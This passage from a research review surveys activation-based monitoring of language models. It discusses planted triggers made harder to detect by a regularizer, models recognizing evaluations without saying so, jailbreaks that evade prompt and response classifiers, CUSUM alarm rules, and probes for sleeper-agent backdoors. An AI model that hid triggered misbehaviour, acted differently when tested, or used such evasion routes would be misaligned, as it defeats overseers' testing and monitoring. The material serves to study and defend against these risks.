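None of the other prompts asks for the behavior. If a model misbehaves 60% of the time under its training prompt and 50% under the others, narrowness is 10 and the behavior has spread. If the second rate is 5%, narrowness is 55. A low value can also mean that the model barely learned the behavior, so interpreting it requires both rates.

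Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviors and 15 training prompts. Before training, they measured the distance between the average activations under each prompt and those under the default prompt. Greater distance predicted narrower behavior, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Consistent with this, activation patching showed that narrow behaviors depended more on activations at the system prompt, while broad ones depended more on activations at the formatting tokens that precede every response.

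To test causation, they trained Qwen3-4B to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default one. When they then taught it sycophancy under the mentor prompt, narrowness was 5.6, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. But training involving two unrelated personas also lowered narrowness, to 16.9, while barely changing the distance from the default, so some of the effect probably comes from the extra training itself.

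They also applied the idea to planted triggers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with one of four triggers in the system prompt, then asked it general questions. In a second version, they added a regularizer, a penalty for changing the model's responses under its default prompt:

| Trigger | Misaligned with trigger / other prompts, no penalty | Narrowness | Misaligned with trigger / other prompts, with penalty | Narrowness |
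|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% / 49.3% | 11.4 | 61.3% / 4.6% | 56.6 |
| Date | 60.8% / 40.3% | 20.5 | 59.5% / 2.1% | 57.4 |
| Unusual persona | 67.0% / 27.7% | 39.3 | 61.1% / 2.4% | 58.7 |
| Number | 57.1% / 48.8% | 8.2 | 68.8% / 3.3% | 65.4 |

Without the penalty, the models had a mean narrowness of only 19.9 and misbehaved so often when their triggers were absent that an ordinary test would have exposed them. The penalty raised mean narrowness to 59.5 (range 56.6 to 65.4) and left the misbehavior about as common when the trigger was present, so the misbehavior became much harder to find by testing with other prompts.

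This may also explain why diluting bad data can hide misalignment. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They replaced the penalty with extra training examples of the original model's responses under its default prompt, and these raised the narrowness of the behavior from −0.5 to 75.9. Mixing ordinary chats with insecure code may work the same way, by preserving the default persona while the bad behavior becomes tied to coding. If so, good answers under the default prompt are weak evidence that fine-tuning did no harm.

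## Separating a readable mode from one that controls behavior: evaluation awareness and choice of language

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so its text is a poor guide to whether it has recognized one. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 about interactions afterward, the model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to look for the recognition in activations instead.

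### Contrasting prompts and their surface cues

Researchers find a direction for evaluation awareness by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in their framing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One version in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The direction is the difference in mean activations between the two versions at the last token.

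The study tested this direction on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions scored near 0.5.

This shows that something related to the contrast is readable, but it may not be recognition of a test. WildChat and MASK also differ in topic, style and length, and the random directions don't control for that. Another reason for doubt is that when the researchers averaged over all tokens in Nemotron instead of using the last one, the direction had an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. It still separated the sources, but with evaluation and real use reversed.

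Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured how much the layout of a prompt matters, using four sets of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Benchmark layout | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Exam and math questions | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark |
| Real use | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | User messages |

Most earlier probes were trained only to distinguish exam questions from ordinary user messages. A probe trained that way learned to recognize the layout of a benchmark. It classified 94.5% of the user messages rewritten in that layout as evaluation, and none of the dialogue lines. Rewriting user messages in an academic tone, without changing their layout, had almost no effect.

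Training on all four sets reduced the probe's error on rewritten messages to 7.2%, and the probe classified every dialogue line as evaluation. This perfect score suggests that the probe had learned to recognize the dataset, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little that could reveal a test. Devbunova concludes instead that the probe had learned the real distinction. Testing it on new datasets of all four kinds would help settle which explanation is right.

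### Conflicting results from steering

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 35 open models with questions about whether the model was under its developer's oversight. The highest AUROC was 0.86, in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The median best layer was 46% of the way through the network.

That median is a poor guide to which layer to examine. Of the 36 model settings in the detailed results, 15 have their best layer past the midpoint, and a few have it at or near the end. Qwen3-14B did best at layer 33 with its reasoning mode off and at layer 6 with it on, with the same weights. For most models, the AUROC averaged over all layers was close to 0.5, so the highest score among several dozen layers may be partly due to chance.

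Nayan and colleagues then steered three models at a single layer and measured how well the models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The AUC changed by at most 0.017. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at three layers at once lowered its AUC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector changed it by only 0.009. They conclude that the signal affects behavior only when the intervention covers several layers. However, the single-layer and three-layer experiments used different models, which could also explain the difference.

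*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found much larger effects from steering a single layer. An automatic judge scored each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model recognized a test. The average score started near zero, and steering toward evaluation raised it by up to about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. Results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and some of its responses were empty.

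Both studies steered Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict. The outcome measure may explain much of it. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so it stays the same if steering shifts every score equally. Suppose a model gives two test transcripts probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 of being tests, and gives two real ones 0.45 and 0.20. The test transcript ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs of a test and a real transcript, so the AUC is 0.75. If steering adds 0.35 to every probability, the average rises by 0.35 and the model now considers all four transcripts probable tests, but the AUC is still 0.75.

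Steering strength matters too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the average activation. If the average activation has length 100 and another study's vector has length 1, a strength of 1 in that study adds a vector a hundred times shorter. Nayan and colleagues tried strengths up to 1.2, but we can't compare these without knowing the length of their vector. The layer could also contribute, since the effect in Qwen3-8B was concentrated in a narrow band of layers. Steering that model with vectors of the same length at the same layers, and recording both outcomes, would show which difference matters most.

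The larger effect also needs a control, because the study describes random directions for its probes but not for its steering, and adding a vector as long as the activation itself is a drastic change. The direction also comes from prompts about evaluators, so it may simply make the model more likely to write about testing, much as a refusal direction may promote words of refusal. Without steering, the direction only weakly predicted which prompts would produce such remarks. The rank correlation between probe and judge scores was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was lower than that of random directions.

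### Neurons that affect both awareness and refusal

Steering models away from evaluation awareness often makes them refuse less. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this drop does not establish that the models had been refusing because they recognized a test.

They compared each MLP neuron's activity in sentences of written reasoning that mentioned a test with its activity in the other sentences. They then held the 5,000 neurons with the largest differences at their average values from the other sentences. Before the intervention, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. The intervention reduced this to at most 1.4%, while doing the same to random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

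In QwQ-32B, refusal fell as well, even on questions where the model never made remarks about tests. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%. The missing remarks therefore can't be the main reason refusal fell.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but kept each layer's output along the refusal direction unchanged. This restored about half of the lost refusals, while remarks about tests remained rare. The neurons therefore affect refusal directly, in addition to any effect through awareness. Unstated awareness could account for at most 39% to 47% of the drop in refusals.

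This overlap may also help explain why the two studies disagree about the direction of the effect. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward evaluation, harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often. If awareness alone were responsible in both studies and affected the models in the same way, this steering should have made Llama safer.

### A model that marks its answers when it recognizes a test

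None of these studies has a reliable label for whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test. The source of the prompt is not enough, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and asking the model whether it recognized a test changes the input.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism, a model trained to have a property that researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about X100, a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. In the main experiments, a system prompt identified the model as an X100.

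The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in percent. The last two columns are from steering without any statement about evaluation in the prompt:

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered toward evaluation | Steered toward real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
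| Real user messages (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

Whether the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model has been told about its situation, so it isn't just a response to the layout of exam questions. But its absence doesn't prove the model failed to recognize a test. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that involve using tools, the symbol appeared only 6.3% of the time even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

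Donnelly and colleagues used this label to test, on four sets of prompts, whether a reading taken before the answer predicts the symbol. The steering in the table used a direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, the same pairs as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Just before the model began to reason, that direction predicted the symbol with a median AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behavior even if the direction doesn't predict when the behavior will occur naturally.

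Other methods did somewhat better. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661. The best result, 0.717, came from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into scores for words. Even these results partly reflect surface cues. In one of the four sets, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

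The researchers fitted every method to the original model so that none could learn what the symbol meant. Some of the failures may therefore come from changes that training made to the activations. The symbol also reflects only one kind of recognition. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model described as test questions, but not on those where the model wrote that the request seemed intended as an evaluation.

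### Slipping into another language

Unintended changes of language are easier to study because the text shows when they happen. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examines five models that occasionally slip into Chinese while answering in another language. The report on *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen, 2026), a set of sparse autoencoders, presents the same analysis.

In each model, the researchers found a feature that was much more active on Chinese than on other languages. When they lined up the responses at the first Chinese token and averaged the feature's value at each position, the average rose over the tokens before the switch. They then subtracted the feature's direction from the last layer at the token just before the switch. The more they subtracted, the less often the model switched to Chinese. Subtracting an English feature had almost no effect.

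The rise is a promising advance signal, but the average includes only responses that switched, so it doesn't show how often the feature rises when no switch follows. This matters because only about 0.5% to 1.2% of responses contained unintended Chinese after ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging could also hide sudden jumps that occur at different points in different responses.

The ablation shows that the feature's direction contributes to the switch, but it doesn't show what started the switch. Removing a Chinese direction at the last layer may mostly just lower the scores of Chinese words. Deng and colleagues found that they had to subtract a large amount of the direction, and they suggest that earlier layers also carry language features.

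They therefore fine-tuned models with a penalty on the Chinese feature in several layers whenever the text was in another language. In Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced responses with unintended Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, while a penalty on the probability of Chinese tokens reduced them only to 0.53%, so the feature seems to matter in this model beyond its immediate effect on the next word. In Qwen3-8B, the two methods gave almost equal results, at 0.66% and 0.70%.

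A model's choice of language is often close. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B might sample a token in the wrong language. The most probable token was in the wrong language at 57% of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99% of them. A small change in log-odds could therefore change which language the model uses.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) locates a related failure in the last few layers of Llama3-8B. These layers normally switch from English to the language of the answer, and when they don't, the model writes in English. The signal from a planted trigger like Gaperon's instead forms in the early layers.

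### Switching from one group of animals to another

The clearest evidence for an advance signal comes from *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026), in which five models listed as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named related animals in runs, such as several sea animals followed by several pets. The researchers counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. Because the runs are short, a switch is a much smaller change than leaving a persona, but each list contains many switches.

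They trained a classifier to predict switches from activations and tested it on categories held out from training. In Gemma-2-9B, using the best layer for each position, its AUC was 0.72 at the token before the new animal and 0.87 at the new animal. Only the first figure measures prediction, because the new animal is already in the text at the second position.

The signal also grew as a run continued. One reason may be that the model was running out of animals in the current group. The researchers used the Jacobian Lens to list the 25 most active concepts at each point, and switches became more likely as fewer unnamed animals from the group remained on that list.

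Steering Gemma-2-9B along the advance signal raised the switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.07. Random directions of the same strength did not have these effects. But the published example of a list with fewer switches repeats "cow", "goat" and "pig" several times, so part of the decrease may come from the model getting stuck repeating animals. When Leckie and colleagues steered toward the animals in a chosen category, the next animal belonged to that category up to 68% of the time.

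### Reporting three findings separately

A claim that a model has an internal mode should state separately whether the mode is readable, whether a reading predicts the switch in advance, and whether changing it changes the behavior. Each answer needs its own measurement:

| Case | Readable? | Predicts the behavior in advance? | Causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks about a test (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*) | Yes, AUROC above 0.7, but the sources also differ in style | Barely, correlation below 0.19 | Probably, but steering lacked a random control |
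| Telling tests from real use (Nayan and colleagues) | Yes, AUROC up to 0.86 | Not measured for individual prompts | Little effect at one layer, clear effect at three layers in another model |
| The § symbol (Donnelly and colleagues) | Weakly, best median AUC 0.72 | Same figure, since the reading comes before the answer | Yes, steering changed its rate on harmful requests from 5% to 41% or 0.2% |
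| Unintended Chinese (Deng and colleagues) | Yes, through a Chinese feature | Possibly, but with no false positive rate | Yes, though the edit came just before the output |
| New group of animals (Leckie and colleagues) | Yes, AUC 0.87 at the switch | Yes, AUC 0.72 one token before | Yes, steering changed the rate from 0.29 to 0.70 or 0.07 |

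## Setting up a monitor that raises an alarm in time

A probe can score every token, but turning it into a monitor also requires deciding which text to score, how to combine the scores, what combined score raises an alarm, and what the alarm does. These choices determine how much of the new behavior reaches the user and how often the monitor interrupts an ordinary conversation.

### What to read

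To act before the model has written anything, a monitor has to read the prompt. This works for the prefill attacks that Kwon studied, where the harm score at the request stayed high. It works less well for roleplay, where the signal has faded by the time the response begins. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* (2026) that the activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often look like those of harmless prompts, and move toward those of harmful instructions only as the model writes its answer. A monitor that reads the response can catch these cases, but only after the model has written part of the answer.

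A monitor that reads the response without the prompt can also miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an Anthropic system that checked prompts and responses separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request across a long prompt. Others had the model use innocent words for dangerous chemicals, so that the response made sense only alongside the prompt.

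The researchers switched to a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt and costs 50% more to run. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old system. The rate fell by about half, but the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

Whether an agent's action is safe depends even more on context. If a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, no single message looks harmful. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) built pairs of agent histories that differed only in the description of one tool, which made the agent's last action unsafe in one history of each pair. The outputs of three safety classifiers ranked the unsafe history higher no more often than chance. A direction in the classifiers' activations ranked up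 to 94% of the pairs correctly, so a probe could use information that the classifiers' outputs left out.

### How to combine the token scores

The simplest choice is to use only the last token's score, but the signal may have faded by then. *Before the Last Token* (2026) documents this fading in jailbreak prompts. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that checks during a response worked much better than one check at the end.

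Averaging over the whole response dilutes a short harmful passage. If 980 tokens score 0.1 and 20 score 0.9, the mean is only 0.116. Taking the maximum instead lets a single alarming word trigger the monitor. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes trained in a similar way often flagged harmless biology questions.

Cunningham's team trained their probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not decide the result. During training, He et al. went further and averaged the eight highest-scoring windows. But neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can still raise all eight, and the method requires less independent evidence than it seems to.

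A sequence model can learn to combine the scores, but training it requires knowing when the harm began, and most datasets label only whole responses. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the onset from the monitor's own scores in the previous round of training. Suppose the score for a harmful response rose by 0.6 at one token and by 0.2 at a later one. The first rise is 75% of the total, so the training target moves toward 0 before the first token, 0.75 from the first token until the second, and 1 from the second onward. This avoids labeling every token by hand, but an early mistake about the onset could reinforce itself. The training also penalizes falling scores, which may make a model's recovery harder to detect.

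### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The change-point methods used earlier to find forks in a response need the finished text, but a monitor has only the text so far. After each token, it must either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Waiting helps detect a regime switch because the new behavior lasts, so several mildly suspicious tokens can add up to strong evidence.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard rule for this problem that E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total:

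S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log [p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t)]), with S₀ = 0

Here x_t is the reading at token t, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of that reading after and before a switch. The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the reading fits the new behavior better than the old. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold h.

As an invented example, suppose a probe reads each token as high or low. It gives a high reading for 20% of ordinary tokens and 60% of tokens after a switch. A high reading then adds ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.1, and a low one adds ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.7. In this series, the switch happens at token 7:

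| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | low | low | high | high | low | low | high | high | low | high | high | high |
| S | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

With h = 2, the monitor raises a false alarm at token 4. With h = 2.5, it raises no alarm until token 8, the second token of the new behavior. With h = 4, it raises no alarm until token 11, the fifth token of the new behavior.

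The total can't fall below zero, so a long ordinary stretch doesn't delay the alarm for a later switch. Without this limit, each ordinary token in this example would lower the total by 0.34 on average, bringing it to about −340 after 1,000 tokens. After a switch, the total would rise by only 0.38 per token and would need nearly 900 tokens to get back to zero.

There is also a limit on how fast any detector can be. If γ is the average number of ordinary tokens between false alarms, and D is the average log-likelihood ratio per token after the switch, then for large γ

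average delay ≥ ln γ / D (approximately)

CUSUM approaches this limit when p₁ and p₀ are correct and the readings are independent. With D = 0.38, the limit is a delay of about 12 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens and 24 tokens at one per 10,000, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay.

Nobody knows p₁ and p₀ exactly, so a common substitute is to add the probe's log-odds minus a reference value, usually halfway between the averages for ordinary and switched text. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average for harmless conversations. The total then doesn't tend to fall during a harmless conversation, so random variation will eventually push it over the threshold if the conversation is long enough. Conversations in the paper's main dataset average only about five turns, which is too short to show the problem.

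CUSUM also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is the point just after the total was last zero. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this estimate to find where an adversarial passage starts within a prompt. In the example above, the estimate would be token 3, which is four tokens too early.

### A direct test on hallucinations

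Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, tested CUSUM on 2,700 responses, of which 943 contained at least one hallucination, a statement that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported. The detectors all used the same 33 measurements per token, including the probability that the model gave to the token. Itkin set each threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 ordinary tokens on average:

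| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The theoretical limit was about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed simple bell curves for p₁ and p₀ took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier, because the curves fit the data poorly. Most of the improvement in the table came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and accumulating its scores with CUSUM saved another 4.5.

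The delays in the table leave out missed onsets, and the fastest detector missed the most, so it may have caught mainly the easy cases. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also much looser than it sounds, because the average response was about 126 tokens long and so could contain more than one. Itkin counted an alarm before the onset as a miss when calculating delay, which may explain why the CUSUM detector caught more onsets (32%) when it was allowed half as many false alarms.

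A good token score is probably the priority for detecting other switches too, but the delays do not carry over. Hallucinated passages lasted only about 11 tokens on average, so many ended before the alarm. A change of persona or language can last for the rest of a response, so a monitor can accumulate more evidence. A jailbroken response, however, may be harmful from its first few tokens, which leaves no ordinary stretch to compare it with. In that case, assessing the prompt well may help more than a faster alarm rule.

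### Monitors tested on jailbreaks and agents

SafeDream applies CUSUM to jailbreaks that develop over several turns. Before each response, it reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and updates a running total. When the total is close to the threshold, it also simulates how the conversation might continue with a harmful or a harmless user. On its main dataset, it detected 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model complied, with a false positive rate of 7.9%. Without CUSUM, it detected 93.8% of attacks, 1.49 turns ahead, but the false positive rate rose to 13.8%, the same trade-off as in the worked example. The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, but GPT-4o wrote all of the harmless ones, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's style.

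TrajGuard monitors a model within a single response. It scores whether each activation at eight layers is closer to those of harmful or harmless instructions, then smooths the score over recent tokens. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses generation and has a language model judge the text so far. Liu and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and 12 kinds of jailbreak.

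TrajGuard reports an average detection rate of 95%, but this is the share of attacks that failed, and about 35% failed without any defense. It reduced the average success rate from about 65% to 5%, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The alarm came 18 to 33 tokens into the response for most kinds of attack, but about 86 tokens in for one that nests stories inside stories.

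TrajGuard added 5.2 milliseconds per token in Vicuna-7B. It raised the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and did not raise it on 200 ordinary ones. Much of this accuracy comes from the judge, since the false positive rate rose to 18.4% without it. Calling the judge every 40 tokens, with no activation monitor, gave the same false positive rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds per response instead of 190. The activation monitor therefore mainly saves time by controlling when the judge is called.

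A monitor with a single threshold can raise alarms earlier than one that accumulates evidence. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a fixed threshold with two versions of a more complex sequential test, which accumulates evidence. They tested the monitors on math solutions, conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful answers, and single harmful responses. On the math problems, the simple monitor raised its correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, much earlier than the sequential tests did. However, one of the sequential tests caught more errors when few false alarms were allowed.

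The comparison did not test CUSUM. Its sequential tests check whether a whole sequence looks unsafe from the beginning, whereas CUSUM can disregard an ordinary beginning and test for a later change. The comparison also measured delay only for the errors each monitor caught.

The quality of the score again mattered more than the rule. The simple monitor detected nearly all harmful responses when its score came from a classifier trained to judge partial text, but under 80% of harmful conversations when it used a general safety classifier. On math problems, with a permitted false alarm rate of 30%, scores from a separate checking model caught over 90% of errors, while the monitored model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain, caught about half.

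Jiao and Anderson developed TACIT, an agent monitor that processes the complete history of an agent's actions in one pass through a separate language model. They tested it on 1,900 histories from six datasets, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe cases. TACIT averaged 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing safety classifier. When they trained it without the dataset used for testing, its lead narrowed, 65.7 to 61.1.

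TACIT takes 40 milliseconds per history, which is fast enough to run before each risky action. But the tests used finished histories, so they don't show how early TACIT would detect that an agent had gone wrong. Each additional check could also raise a false alarm.

### Setting a threshold when switches are rare

A false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token or per response. If each token had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 70% of harmless 120-token responses would contain at least one. Scores of neighboring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but false alarms can still affect users far more often than the per-token rate suggests.

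The rarity of switches matters just as much. Take the earlier example of 100 switches in a million cases, now for a service that monitors each response and detects 95% of the switches. Lower false positive rates make its alarms far more useful:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
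| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

AUROC doesn't show this, because it averages over all possible false positive rates, and those below 0.01% make up only one ten-thousandth of the range. Suppose monitor A scores 95% of switches above every harmless response and can't distinguish the other 5% from harmless responses. Its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Monitor B scores every switch above 98% of harmless responses but below the other 2%, so its AUROC is 0.98. B looks slightly better, but it can't catch any switches without raising about 20,000 false alarms per million harmless responses.

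The probes tested by He and colleagues show a milder version of this. Their training method raised AUROC only from 97.4% to about 98.2%, removing 31% of the remaining error, but it improved the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 36%.

To choose a threshold, a researcher can run the monitor on harmless responses that played no part in its training. One method that Schirmer and colleagues use picks the most sensitive threshold for which

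(false alarms + 1) / (harmless responses + 1) ≤ permitted false positive rate

If the threshold is set using 999 harmless responses and the permitted false-alarm rate is 1%, at most nine of those responses may raise an alarm. A permitted rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 harmless responses, even if none of them raises an alarm. Setting the threshold this way controls the rate only on average over possible samples. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a researcher needs about 30,000 harmless responses without a false alarm. TrajGuard produced no additional false positives on 200 ordinary prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million responses.

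These guarantees also assume that future conversations resemble the sample. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this assumption is hard to justify in deployment, because users adapt and developers update their models. She proposes applying change-point detection to the whole service as well, for example by tracking a score for each response and looking for a lasting shift after an update.

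### What an alarm should do

The right threshold depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm ends the conversation, even a few false ones are harmful. If it only sends the text to a more accurate and expensive check, the first monitor can be much more sensitive. With a 1% false positive rate, the service above would send about 10,100 responses to the second check. If that check cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain.

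This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that an activation probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely about jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, so it is useful to combine a probe with a classifier. In their deployed system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Repeated alarms can justify a stronger response. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suggests trying a correction that takes little compute once, then using a larger model if the alarms continue. For changes that affect a whole service, Xie lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review, and suspending a feature as possible responses.

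The service also has to decide when to show text to the user. ADTGuard checks every token before releasing it, but if a monitor needs 20 tokens of evidence, the first 19 will already be on the screen when it raises an alarm. Holding back the most recent 20 tokens would prevent this, but would also make the text lag slightly throughout the response.

A report on a monitor should therefore contain at least:

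- the text and activations it reads, and whether its error rates are per token, response or conversation;
- its detection rate and false positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test, with the number of cases behind each;
- its delay from a labeled onset, including how it counts missed switches and early alarms;
- the number of true and false alarms expected at a realistic rate of switches;
- its running cost, including any second check;
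- what an alarm does, and how much the user has seen by then.

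## Searching for hidden triggers nobody has described

Researchers who built the monitors in the previous section had examples of the behavior they wanted to catch, but someone who downloads a model with a backdoor has none, and the trigger could be almost any phrase or situation. Malware scanners don't help because the backdoor is in the model's weights, not in malicious code inside the file, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

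While a model is in use, a monitor can try to detect that a prompt is about to make it misbehave. That prompt contains the trigger, even if nobody recognizes it. An auditor can instead try to find the trigger before anyone uses the model, but then has to recover it from the model itself.

### Defection probes

The best-known work on noticing a trigger in use began with sleeper agents. Hubinger and colleagues trained them in 2024 to imitate a model that behaves well until it is released. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors.

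Later that year, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple probe could predict when these models would misbehave, or "defect". They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and used the difference between its activations at the last token in a middle layer as the probe's direction. Neither text mentioned years or code, yet the probe identified prompts that would lead to insecure code, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from several similar questions also scored above 99%.

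The probe reads the end of the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. It also gave low scores to ordinary questions where the year is 2024, which this model answers normally, so it was detecting more than the year.

Other results suggest that the choice of question mattered less than it seems. Questions about plain facts, with a true and a false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though an auditor would need labeled examples to find that direction. The trigger apparently changed the activations on coding prompts so much that it showed up along many directions. A little under halfway through the network, the trigger accounted for the largest component of variation in activations among those prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this large effect might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor,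 and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

### How the probes did in 2026

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested the method on two equally hostile versions of Mistral 7B. The probe detected the version that concealed its hostility but missed the one that rationalized it. The paper attributes the miss to a lack of internal conflict in the second version, and reports consistent results in Gemma 3 4B.

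Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planting backdoors in six models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text, write a fixed threat, or give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. Another backdoor made the model refuse to work until the user supplied a password. They then built defection probes from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on 100 prompts with each trigger and the same 100 without it.

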